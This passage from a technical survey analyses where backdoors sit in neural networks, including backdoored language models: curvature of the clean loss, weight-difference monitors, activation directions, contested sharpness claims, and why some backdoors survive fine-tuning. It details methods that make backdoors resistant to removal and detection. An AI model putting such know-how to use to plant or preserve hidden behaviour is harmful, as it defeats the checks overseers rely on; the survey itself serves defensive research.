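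A backdoor that can be removed by changing one part of a network may also be stored in other parts. Suppose the trigger produces a signal of 1, which the backbone multiplies by 2 and the final layer then multiplies by 3, adding 6 to the score of the attacker's label. If the attack needs to add at least 4 to override the correct label, halving either multiplier stops it, because the added score falls to 3. One researcher could change the backbone and another the final layer, and each could report having found the backdoor. The backbone experiments are weaker evidence still because they reduced clean accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points, so the retraining evidently changed much more than the backdoor.

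### Angles between gradients

*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, a study of 14 attacks and 12 defences, compares the gradients that clean and triggered inputs produce across all of a network's weights, rather than in one chosen part. It measures the angle between the average gradient over a batch of clean inputs and the average over a batch of triggered inputs, and calls this angle the attack's orthogonality.

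Their other measure, linearity, concerns the neurons that respond most strongly to triggered inputs. They added random noise to these neurons' inputs, recorded how the outputs changed, and fitted a linear relationship between the two. The score is the share of the variation that the fit explains, so 1 means a perfectly linear response.

On CIFAR-10, a network with the usual patch trigger scored 78.8 degrees and 0.99. A network with a "composite" trigger, which combines ordinary features, scored 43.0 degrees and 0.68, and a clean network scored 42.3 degrees and 0.47. Of the 13 attacks scored on this dataset, seven had angles above 70 degrees, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues treat as roughly orthogonal.

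That standard is generous, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly 90 degrees apart. At 70 degrees, about 12 per cent of the backdoor gradient's squared length still lies along the average clean gradient, and at 43 degrees more than half does. These networks partly separated clean and backdoor behaviour but did not store them independently.

A wide angle between the backdoor gradient and the average clean gradient also does not imply that the clean loss is flat along the backdoor gradient. If two clean inputs have gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1), their average is (0, 0.1), and a backdoor gradient of (1, 0) is at 90 degrees to it. But the average squared clean gradient, which approximates the curvature, is 1 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second, so the backdoor gradient lies entirely in the sharper direction. The average gradient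 does not reflect this sharpness because the two clean gradients cancel along the first direction, and near a minimum the gradients of different inputs must largely cancel.

The angles partly predict which backdoors are easy to remove. Four removal methods, including Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning, reduced the patch attack's success rate to below 4 per cent but left the composite attack's at between 52 and 95 per cent. There are clear exceptions, though. A warping trigger with an angle of only 65 degrees fell below 2 per cent with every method, while a striped pattern at 72 degrees still had a success rate of 79 per cent after Fine-Pruning.

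The angle also depends on what the backdoor must recognise. It fell to about 50 degrees when the patch trigger had to work only on images of one class, which requires the network to combine the trigger with its ordinary features for that class. This supports the suspicion that standard triggers, which work on any image, make backdoors look more separate than they need to be.

Linearity is useful for detecting some backdoors from the weights. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a detector on the raw weights of 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks for each of three attacks. The detector separated the two groups perfectly for the patch trigger but did only slightly better than chance for the warping trigger, which had a lower linearity score. Three attacks are too few to establish a general relationship between linearity and detectability. A linear response can also occur in either sharp or flat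 directions.

### The largest changes in the weights

If the original model is available, one can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and look for the largest changes. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, did this for language models. Let ΔW be the change in a weight matrix that receives activations a. The fine-tuned matrix then produces an output that differs from the original by ΔW·a. A singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts,

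ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest first. Each part responds to a pattern v in the input and adds a multiple of the pattern u to the output, and the singular value σ gives the size of the change.

Zhong and Raghunathan took the top 20 output patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. They recorded how closely the model's activations matched each pattern during ordinary conversations, then flagged any later text for which a match fell outside the usual range. In one model whose backdoor bypassed its refusals, a single pattern from layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

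Results on other backdoored models depended on the type of fine-tuning. For models trained with LoRA, a method that restricts each ΔW to a small number of parts, the monitor flagged every triggered response for four of five triggers and two thirds of them for the fifth. For models in which fine-tuning could change every weight, it flagged an average of 99, 73 and 56 per cent of triggered responses for three triggers. The false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations was about 1 per cent or less. Unrestricted fine-tuning may spread the backdoor over more parts, or fill the top 20 with other changes.

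The largest weight changes are not necessarily signs of a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan found that the leading patterns of change in ordinary commercial models corresponded to marketing plans, equation solving and requests for image-generation prompts. These patterns show what fine-tuning changed most, so they include a backdoor only if it required a relatively large change.

### Why the largest change can also be the flattest

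A backdoor can dominate the weight difference and still barely affect the clean loss. Suppose that

ΔW = 10u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.1u₂v₂ᵀ,

where only the trigger produces the pattern v₁, while v₂ is common in ordinary text. The clean loss has no curvature along the first part, because v₁ᵀa is zero on every clean input. Suppose that its curvature along the second part is 1.

| Part of the change | Size | Clean curvature | Increase in clean loss |
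|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 10 | 0 | ½ × 0 × 10² = 0 |
| Ordinary behaviour | 0.1 | 1 | ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 |

The backdoor ranks first by size and last by curvature of the clean loss. On a triggered prompt with v₁ᵀa = 1, the matrix adds 10u₁ to its output, which a monitor can easily detect. On clean prompts, it adds nothing along u₁.

The formula H⁻¹g suggests that low curvature and a large weight change will often occur together, because low curvature allows a large change. Keenan and colleagues rank directions by clean curvature, and Zhong and Raghunathan rank them by the size of the change, so both could find the same backdoor, the former among the directions with the lowest curvature and the latter among those with the largest change. But if fine-tuning also teaches the model a new skill that substantially changes its ordinary answers, the largest part of ΔW may well lie in a sharp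 direction, so size alone cannot show that a direction is flat.

### Directions in a network's activations

A direction in activations is a pattern across many neurons' outputs, not a change to the weights. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found such directions by running pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger, through a network and averaging the difference in activations at each layer. This requires knowing the trigger, so the method is suited to studying a known backdoor rather than discovering one.

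They then tested whether the direction controlled the backdoor, using 33 networks in which the attack succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images produced the attacker's label 93.7 per cent of the time on average. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label in 53.8 per cent of cases. They also removed the direction from the weights. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes to the network's shared internal signal becomes

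W − rrᵀW,

so it can no longer write anything along r. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent. The one kind of attack that survived used a blended pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Every other attack ended below 5 per cent.

This experiment connects activations with weights. Replacing every W in this way is a single step in parameter space that destroys most backdoors and reduces clean accuracy only slightly, as expected of a step in a selective, fairly flat direction. However, the curvature at the start of the step and the change in clean loss cannot be determined from accuracy at the end.

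The layer in which the direction becomes effective depends on the trigger, so no single layer holds the backdoor in all these networks. The networks divide an image into patches and use a special token to collect information for the final prediction. For subtle triggers spread over the whole image, the direction reached this token in earlier layers than it did for fixed patches and patterns. With one subtle trigger, it first had an effect there around layer 5 or 6 of 12 on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise subtle distortions in each patch separately, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in different places.

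In late layers, the direction may represent the attacker's label more than the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues note that subtracting it in those layers might simply stop the network from ever choosing that label. Controlling the output by intervening near the end of the network is therefore weaker evidence of having found the trigger mechanism.

### When the original trigger stops working

A low attack success rate after a repair shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain part of the mechanism that the trigger used. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in convolutional networks in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They computed the average difference between the features of clean and triggered images. Moving clean features along this direction by 60 per cent of the usual distance raised the average probability of the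 attacker's label from 7 per cent to about 90 per cent, and moving them the full distance raised it to nearly 100 per cent.

They then repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and looked for other changes to the images that moved the features in the same direction.

| Repair method | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning while perturbing neurons | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| Fine-tuning to match a clean network's attention maps | 7–10% | 63–85% |

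Random guessing among ten classes would give the attacker's label about 10 per cent of the time, so the original trigger had almost stopped working. Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs broke the link between one input pattern and a region of feature space but left the region in place. If they are right, much of the evidence from pruning and fine-tuning shows where a network recognises the original trigger, and reveals less about where it stores the rest of the backdoor.

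Ordinary classifiers also make mistakes when someone alters an image in a carefully chosen way. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can produce the attacker's label without using the backdoor, so they guided their search along the backdoor direction. But they also found that this direction strongly raises the final layer's score for the attacker's label, so an image altered to get that label without the backdoor may move in much the same direction. The strongest control would be to run the same search on networks that never had a backdoor, with the same label and the same limit on changes to the image. Success would be evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it exceeded the level found in those networks.

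### What each method counts as a location

The methods could disagree about where a backdoor is without any of them making a measurement error, because each uses a different criterion.

| Source | What counts as finding the backdoor | Connection with flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Neurons that are dormant on clean inputs and whose removal stops the attack | Direct, if the neurons are fully off on clean inputs |
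| Wu and Wang | Neurons that can produce the attacker's label without a trigger when their weights change | Flat for small changes at most |
| Karim and colleagues | A part of the network whose retraining stops the attack | Depends on which changes the training makes |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | Triggered inputs whose average gradient is at a wide angle to the clean one | None guaranteed |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | A large part of the weight difference that triggered prompts activate unusually strongly | Likely if the clean loss limited the change |
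| Karayalçin and colleagues | A direction in activations that turns the backdoor on when added and off when removed | Indirect, through the weight change that removes it |
| Abad and colleagues | A region of feature space that produces the attacker's label, whichever input reaches it | None measured |
| Keenan and colleagues | Directions of low clean curvature that contain the backdoor's gradients or weight difference | Part of the definition |

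For a simple backdoor, most of these criteria can identify the same part of the network. In the earlier stop-sign classifier with three coordinates, changing the third weight from 0 to −10 creates the backdoor. That weight accounts for the whole weight difference, has no effect on clean inputs, and lies in a direction of zero curvature, and setting it back to zero removes the backdoor. The composite attack is much harder to locate. Its trigger consists of ordinary features, the angle between its gradients and the clean ones is barely larger than the 42 degrees measured in a clean network, and pruning neurons leaves it largely intact. One could still compute the weight difference and rank its parts by size or curvature, but the parts that produce the backdoor might also be necessary for handling clean inputs.

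## Whether backdoored models sit in sharper minima

Two papers seem to contradict the idea that backdoors lie in flat directions. In 2023, Karim and colleagues reported that training on poisoned data takes a network to a sharper minimum than training on clean data. In 2024, they repeated the claim and added a theorem to support it. They argue that the minimum is sharper because a backdoored network has to fit both ordinary images with their correct labels and triggered images with the attacker's label.

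Backdoored models could sit in sharper minima overall even if every backdoor lay in flat directions. It is less clear whether they do. *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that most backdoored networks of the same design were fairly flat on clean images.

### The reported difference

Both papers mainly use PreActResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. For most attacks, Karim and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the training images. They estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian over all the network's weights. The largest eigenvalue was 20.1 for a clean network.

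| Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 573.8 | 6,625.8 |
| Blended pattern | 715.5 | 7,598.3 |
| Trojan | 616.3 | 8,046.4 |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each image) | 564.2 | 7,108.5 |

The 2024 paper adds four more attacks, with largest eigenvalues between 514.1 and 717.6. All eight backdoored networks were therefore about 26 to 36 times as sharp as the clean one. Clean and backdoored networks looked similarly sharp early in training and differed clearly only after about 100 epochs, when accuracy and attack success had nearly levelled off.

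A single clean figure does not show how much sharpness varies among clean networks trained from different random starting points. The measurements also do not correct for the size of the weights. In a network with batch normalisation, multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by 10 leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by 100. Weight size alone would explain a thirtyfold gap only if the clean network's weights were about 5.5 times as large as the backdoored network's. That is unlikely if both were trained with the same settings, so something else probably accounts for most of the gap.

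### A flat path to a sharp point

Suppose that a network has two weights, a and b, and that its clean loss is

L = ½a²(1 + b²).

The clean loss is zero whenever a = 0, whatever the value of b. If the backdoor requires b = 3, an attacker can move from b = 0 to b = 3 along the line a = 0 without changing the clean loss.

On that line, the curvature is 1 + b² along a and zero along b, and the mixed second derivative is zero. The move therefore raises the largest eigenvalue from 1 to 10, although the weight difference lies entirely in a direction of zero curvature. Keenan and colleagues, who project the weight difference onto the Hessian's eigenvectors, would correctly find the backdoor in a flat direction, while Karim and colleagues, who measure the curvature at the end point, would correctly find a sharper minimum.

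Moving b from 0 to 3 makes the network more sensitive to changes in a. Shifting a by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the clean loss at b = 0 and 0.05 at b = 3.

A flat path can also end at a flatter point. If the clean loss were ½a²(1 + (b − 3)²), moving from b = 0 to b = 3 along a = 0 would lower the curvature along a from 10 to 1. Knowing that a backdoor lies in a flat direction is therefore not enough to determine whether the backdoored model is sharper or flatter than the original. The Hessian at the starting point is not enough either, because the change in curvature depends on higher derivatives.

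Some measures of flatness, such as the local learning coefficient, would not detect this change. The coefficient describes how quickly the volume of nearby parameter settings with a loss below ε shrinks as ε approaches zero. In the first example, the loss is below ε when |a| is less than √(2ε/(1 + b²)). The volume is therefore proportional to √ε at both b = 0 and b = 3, so the coefficient, which is the exponent of ε, is ½ in both cases. The coefficient depends on how many directions the data constrain, and in what way, but not on how strongly. A backdoor could make the model ten times sharper without changing the coefficient, so measuring it would not settle whether backdoored models sit in sharper minima.

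### Which images the Hessian includes

The 2023 paper describes the Hessian as computed on the clean training set. The 2024 paper refers to training samples with their correct labels. In its proof, these are the clean images plus the triggered images with their original labels instead of the attacker's.

The loss on that mixture measures how well the network would do if it ignored the trigger, which makes it different from both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. A backdoored network does very badly on the triggered part, so it is not at a minimum of this loss, and "a sharper minimum" does not accurately describe what its Hessian shows.

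The two descriptions cannot both fit the numbers, because the four attacks in the table have identical eigenvalues and traces in both papers, to the last decimal place. The difference could matter a great deal. Suppose that the curvature along some direction is 20 on clean images and 5,560 on triggered images with their correct labels. If one image in ten carries the trigger, the average is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5,560 = 574.

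A network no sharper than the clean one on clean images would then have a largest eigenvalue of at least 574, about the figure for BadNets. Removing the backdoor could also greatly reduce this eigenvalue, because the network would start to classify the triggered images correctly. Sharpness would fall along with attack success because it was partly a measure of the backdoor. If the 2023 description is right, this explanation is wrong and the measurements are much better evidence for the claim.

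The sample was also small. For CIFAR-10, the 2024 paper estimates the Hessian from a single batch of 200 images.

### What the theorem proves

The 2024 theorem uses the idea of a smoothness constant. If moving the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the gradient of the loss on an input x by at most L times the distance moved,

‖∇ℓ(x, θ₁) − ∇ℓ(x, θ₂)‖ ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

then the curvature on that input can never exceed L. Let L_c be this constant for clean images and L_b the constant for triggered images with their correct labels. The theorem states that L_c is smaller than L_b and that the backdoored network's overall loss has smoothness constant L_b. Karim and colleagues infer that the backdoored network reaches a sharper minimum.

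The inference fails because a smoothness constant is only an upper bound on curvature. Suppose the bounds are 50 for the clean network and 100 for the backdoored one. The actual curvatures could be 40 and 10, respectively, which would make the backdoored network flatter. Proving that the backdoored network is sharper would require a lower bound on its curvature that is greater than the upper bound on the clean network's curvature.

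The constants also apply to a whole region of parameter space rather than to a single point. A clean network and a backdoored network are two points on the same clean loss surface, so L_c is the same for both. The theorem's constant is larger for the backdoored network only because the loss also includes triggered images, so it does not measure that network's sharpness on clean images.

Even the inequality between L_c and L_b rests on an informal argument. Karim and colleagues suppose that a small group of weights controls the backdoor, and that a slight change to those weights makes the network ignore the trigger. The gradient would then change abruptly on triggered images but hardly at all on clean ones. This may well describe many backdoors, but it amounts to assuming that the backdoor is fragile, which is a claim about backdoor flatness.

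The 2023 paper argues, more intuitively, that the loss surface must be rough because a trigger that is small compared with the whole image completely changes the prediction. But the trigger's effect shows that the model is sensitive to its input, which doesn't imply that the loss is sensitive to the weights. In the earlier stop-sign classifier, changing the third weight from 0 to −10 makes the score very sensitive to the trigger but leaves the clean loss and its entire Hessian unchanged.

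### Measurements that disagree

*BackdoorBench* (2024) measured sharpness separately on clean and triggered images, so it is clear which data each measurement refers to. It used the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate as most of the tests by Karim and colleagues, and estimated each Hessian from 1,024 randomly chosen images.

On clean images, most of the backdoored networks were at relatively flat points. The exception was WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, with a largest eigenvalue of 176.2. That is about a third of the lowest value Karim and colleagues report for their eight attacks. Values above 500 are therefore not a general feature of backdoored networks of this kind. *BackdoorBench* does not compare these figures with a clean network's, so they do not establish whether backdoored networks are as flat as clean ones.

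The results on triggered images varied more. Three attacks that use the same trigger for every image produced a surface even flatter than the clean one, while three whose trigger varies from image to image could produce a very sharp one. BadNets was an exception, as it uses the same patch for every image but produced a very sharp surface. A single sharpness figure computed on a mix of clean and triggered images would therefore depend heavily on the attack.

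*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) tested logistic regression on MNIST digits. This model has only one minimum for a given dataset, so differences between the clean and poisoned versions are not due to chance in where training stopped. Poisoning only slightly raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, but it raised the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input pixels much more. This fits the distinction between sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the weights.

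They explain the small effect with linear regression, where the Hessian depends on the inputs but not on their labels. Wrong labels therefore do not affect it, and a faint trigger in a few images changes it only slightly. They conclude that the Hessian with respect to the weights cannot measure poisoning. This conclusion is too strong for deep networks, where changing the weights changes the features that later layers receive, and so changes the Hessian as well.

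The linear classifier that Seddik and Seddik analysed shows even more clearly that having to fit both clean and poisoned data does not by itself force a model into a sharper minimum. The Hessian of its squared loss on clean data is the same at every setting of the weights, so the backdoored classifier is exactly as sharp as the clean one, even though the attack works.

Including the poisoned examples would change the result even here. In the worked case, they made up 0.5 per cent of the training data and lay 20 standard deviations out along the trigger direction, which adds 0.005 × 20² = 2 to the curvature in that direction. At the same weights, the curvature along the trigger is therefore 1 on clean data and 3 on the training set.

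Sharpness also depends on how the attacker makes the backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) compared models whose weights were edited directly with poisoned models. Their largest eigenvalues were mostly similar on clean data, but those of the edited models were usually lower on triggered data.

### Two methods that smooth the network

Karim and colleagues built two removal methods on the idea that a backdoor should disappear if the network moves to a smoother minimum. The 2023 method is the natural-gradient fine-tuning of the last layer described earlier, which uses a set of clean images 1 per cent the size of the training set. Its Fisher information matrix, F, is the average of each image's gradient multiplied by its own transpose. To protect clean performance, a penalty multiplies the squared change in each weight by that weight's diagonal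 entry in F. Across 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method lowered the attack success rate by an average of 95 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

The 2024 method, Fisher-information-guided purification, penalises sharpness directly. It minimises

L + η_F Tr(F) + ½η_r Σ F̄ᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

where θ̄ holds the weights of the backdoored network, F̄ is the Fisher matrix at those weights, and η_F and η_r set the strength of the two penalties. The trace of F stands in for the trace of the Hessian, which would take far longer to compute at every step. A faster version decomposes each weight matrix into fixed patterns and retrains only their strengths, the singular values. For a layer with 819,200 weights, that leaves 256 numbers to adjust. The faster version lowered the attack success rate by an average of 96 points across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

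Both methods were least effective against the composite trigger. Its success rate fell from 93 per cent to 25 per cent with the first method and to 15 per cent with the second.

Each paper reports that its own method reduced the largest eigenvalue for BadNets from 573.8 to 2.79 and the trace from 6,625.8 to 16.94. The final eigenvalues and traces for the blended, Trojan and dynamic attacks also match. Two different algorithms are very unlikely to produce identical results to two decimal places, so the 2024 figures do not independently confirm the 2023 ones.

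### Whether smoothing removes the backdoor

Sharpness and attack success fell together in these experiments, but ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network also reduced both without any smoothing penalty. For BadNets, it lowered the largest eigenvalue to 4.42 and the attack success rate to 4.9 per cent. Retraining on clean images could therefore have caused both drops.

The 2024 paper tests the smoothing term more directly by leaving it out. The average success rate over eight attacks fell from 99.7 per cent to 4.6 per cent without the term and to 1.5 per cent with it. The rest of the procedure was therefore enough for about 97 per cent of the reduction. The paper gives no sharpness figures for the networks trained without the term, so they may have become smoother anyway, but most of the effect clearly did not require deliberate smoothing.

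Karim and colleagues also tried an attack in which the smoothing term was active while the network learned the backdoor. This experiment is their best evidence that smoothness itself hinders backdoors.

| Strength of smoothing | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 95.9% | 92.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% | 92.3% | 5.4% |
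| 0.5 | 76.0% | 91.7% | 7.0% |

Smoothing made the backdoor harder to learn, but it still worked on three quarters of triggered images even with the strongest penalty. The backdoors that remained after this training were also slightly harder to remove.

Results for Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning conflict. According to the 2024 paper, pruning lowered the largest eigenvalue from 573.8 to 8.42 for BadNets and from 715.5 to 8.65 for the blended attack. *BackdoorBench* tested the same method on the same two attacks, and the clean surface became sharper. If pruning removed the backdoors in those tests too, removal does not require a smoother minimum. *BackdoorBench* also warns that a Hessian computed on triggered images means little for a repaired network, because the network is no longer at a minimum of the backdoor loss. The same is true of a Hessian computed for a backdoored network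 on triggered images with their correct labels.

Greater confidence could explain some of the smoothing, because the loss curves less when a classifier's predicted probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. For example, doubling the last layer's weights changes no predictions, but if it raises the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.99, the curvature along those weights falls to about an eighth.

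Training for a hundred epochs on 500 clean images would probably make a network more confident about similar images. The penalty on the trace of F directly encourages this, because the trace is the average squared length of each image's gradient, which shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of the correct label. In the 2023 experiments, the repaired network was less accurate than the clean one but much smoother, with a largest eigenvalue of about 2.7 compared with 20.1. At least the part of the fall below 20.1 cannot come from undoing damage that the backdoor caused.

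The sharp-minimum account also does not explain why the natural gradient succeeds where ordinary gradient descent fails. When only the last layer is trained, the usual classification loss is a convex function of that layer's weights, so ordinary descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, contrary to what Karim and colleagues suggest. It must instead have been slow, as one would expect if the necessary change lies along flat directions.

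Their longer runs support this. The blended attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time after 100 epochs of ordinary gradient descent on the last layer, but only 7 per cent of the time after 2,500 epochs. Over the same interval, the success rate of the dynamic attack fell from 94 to 57 per cent, and that of BadNets only from 98 to 82 per cent.

### Judging a model without a clean twin

A buyer with no clean version of a network to compare it with would need a sharpness cut-off above which to treat it as suspicious. In the measurements by Karim and colleagues, a largest eigenvalue of 200 would separate the clean network from all the backdoored ones. The same cut-off would miss the WaNet network in *BackdoorBench*, and presumably the flatter ones too. Sharpness also depends on the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and choice of test images, so a cut-off that worked for one set of networks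 could easily fail for another.

More recent work also counts against a simple sharpness test. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) compared normal models with faulty ones, including backdoored models, and found that sharpness measured only at the model's final parameters can fail to reveal the fault. They explain that a model may be sharp on a few examples, such as memorised passages, but look flat on average across all examples. It may also sit in a small flat region surrounded by sharper ones.

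To compute their alternative, directional sharpness, they move the weights through a few small steps, each chosen to raise the loss on a random batch of training examples, and measure the sharpness after each step. The sharpness should stay steady if the model is in a wide flat region and soon rise if the flat region is narrow. This measure flagged backdoored models more reliably than ordinary sharpness did. It requires the training data, which a buyer often does not have, so Tan and colleagues also describe a cryptographic proof that lets the seller show that the value is correct without revealing the data.

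Overall sharpness would not be a dependable test even if the defender had a clean network trained with the same settings. The defender would need several such networks, all measured on the same clean images, to learn how much sharpness normally varies. An attacker could still add a smoothing penalty and keep most of the backdoor's success. And a defender who has the exact model the attacker started from can subtract its weights and examine the difference directly, as Zhong and Raghunathan did.

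## Flatness around a backdoor and its survival under fine-tuning

A buyer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still fine-tune it on clean data to try to remove one. This often works, although it should rarely work if backdoors lie where the clean loss is flat, because clean examples would then give almost no gradient in the directions that would remove the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned image classifiers after ten attacks. The attack success rate fell below 2 per cent for patch triggers but was still 93.9 per cent for a trigger made of smooth, low-frequency patterns. The average was 38.8 per cent.

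The puzzle mostly comes from confusing low curvature with a small gradient. Planting a backdoor in a nearly flat direction usually moves the weights a long way along it, so the gradient of the clean loss at the backdoored weights need not be small. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how quickly the backdoor loss rises along the way.

### The clean gradient in flat directions

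Fine-tuning removes the poisoned examples, whose gradient had balanced that of the clean examples, so only the clean gradient remains. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the size of this gradient is λ times the distance that the backdoor moved the weights. That distance was proportional to g/λ, where g is the slope of the backdoor loss, so λ cancels and the clean gradient is proportional to g.

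In the earlier three-direction example, the curvatures were 100, 1 and 0.01, and the weights moved by 0.01, 1 and 10. Multiplying each pair gives clean gradients of 1, 1 and 0.1, which equal the backdoor slopes. The clean gradient is weakest in the flattest direction only because the backdoor slope was weakest there.

Low curvature slows the return to the clean model. With learning rate r, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining movement along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − rλ. When r is 0.01, as in the table, the movement along the sharpest direction disappears in a single step.

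| Steps | Movement left at curvature 1 | Movement left at curvature 0.01 | Backdoor's effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 90% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 37% | 18% |

Each tenfold increase in training removes roughly another quarter of the original effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models that resumed clean pretraining after a few batches of poisoned text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. A backdoor spread over a wide range of curvatures would fade this way, but other mechanisms could also produce a logarithmic decline.

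A modest change in the learning rate can therefore decide whether a backdoor survives. In the example, 500 steps at a rate of 0.005 leave 53 per cent of the backdoor's effect, while the same number at 0.01 leave 48 per cent. If the attack needs half its original effect to work, it survives fine-tuning at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Pham, Ta and colleagues observed a similar switch in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. On a dataset of German traffic signs, a patch attack still succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.005, but only 3.1 per cent of the time at 0.01.

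*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports the same sensitivity for a model that reasons in continuous internal states instead of words. After 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning at learning rates up to 0.00003, the attack still worked at least 99 per cent of the time. At 0.0001, it worked 33 per cent of the time without weight decay, 69 per cent with a small amount, and never with the largest amount tested. These runs do not show a consistent effect of weight decay, since the attack worked more often with a little than with none. In principle, though, weight decay can erase a backdoor even along exactly flat directions, because it shrinks every weight.

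High learning rates can also move a network outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. If rλ is greater than 2 along a sharp direction, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weights may end up in a different valley. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned a ten-class ImageNet classifier at a learning rate of 0.01, the patch attack's success rate dropped to 10.5 per cent, but clean accuracy also dropped, from 89.7 to 51.4 per cent. The change in the weights was probably more abrupt than a slow return to the clean model.

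None of this helps if the clean loss is exactly flat. For instance, training on clean examples never changes the third weight of the stop-sign classifier, no matter how many steps it runs. In a deep network, fine-tuning could still disable such a weight by changing the layers before it. Fine-tuning often removes backdoors, which is evidence that they seldom depend only on weights that clean training can neither change nor disable.

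### Images the model has already learned

The clean gradient also depends on which clean images the defender uses. Zhu and colleagues and Pham and colleagues tested an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image. Both groups trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of the images poisoned, then fine-tuned them at a learning rate of 0.01 on a clean set 5 per cent the size of the training data. Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 82.2 per cent after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, while Pham and colleagues measured 8.5 per cent after 50.

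One likely reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on images the network had already learned, whereas Pham and colleagues used images left out of the original training. An image produces very little gradient when the network already labels it correctly with near certainty. The two studies also trained their backdoored networks differently, which may explain part of the difference.

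Zhu and colleagues measured the gradients in the last convolutional layer and found that they were tiny for all 512 neurons. They ranked the neurons by how much their outputs changed when the trigger appeared, and the neurons most involved in the backdoor had gradients about the same size as the others. If the backdoor occupied neurons that hardly affect the clean loss, those neurons should have had smaller gradients than the rest. But this test compares only whole neurons, and a single neuron's weights can include both sharp and flat directions.

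### Along the line to the fine-tuned model

Pham and colleagues followed the losses along the straight line from a backdoored model θ_B to its fine-tuned version θ_F,

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ_B + tθ_F,

with t running from 0 to 1. For conventionally backdoored models, as described earlier, the clean loss stays level along this line while the backdoor loss climbs. The line is therefore a direction in which the weights can travel a long way without harming clean performance but not without harming the backdoor. This is good evidence that such selective directions exist, and it covers a finite distance, unlike a Hessian.

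Pham and colleagues plotted the clean loss on test images. Although that loss was level along the line, the loss on the fine-tuning images could have fallen and so moved the weights along it.

They also made backdoored models by combining SAM with continual learning, a family of methods that keep a network from forgetting an earlier task when it learns a new one. Along the line from one of these models to its fine-tuned version, both losses stayed low, and clean performance improved slightly. The patch attack still worked every time after 200 epochs of fine-tuning. Early in fine-tuning, the clean gradients were much smaller than in conventional models.

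Small gradients help a backdoor survive by keeping the weights from moving far, while a flat backdoor loss separately helps by making movement less harmful to the backdoor. These models had just finished 100 epochs of training on clean images alone, which Pham and colleagues expect to make later clean gradients small. The gradient measurements therefore cannot show that the region was flatter.

An ablation that leaves out one ingredient at a time separates the two more clearly. The table gives the success rate of the patch attack on CIFAR-10 after four kinds of repair. "Distillation" fine-tunes one copy of the network and uses it to guide the fine-tuning of another.

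| How the backdoored model was made | Fine-tuning at 0.005 | Fine-tuning at 0.01 | Distillation | SAM fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| SAM only | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Continual learning only | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using SAM alone protected the backdoor almost completely against SAM fine-tuning but very little against any other kind. Continual learning alone had nearly the opposite result. If a flatter region were enough to preserve a backdoor, SAM alone should have protected it against every kind of fine-tuning, so flatness explains at most part of the combined method's success.

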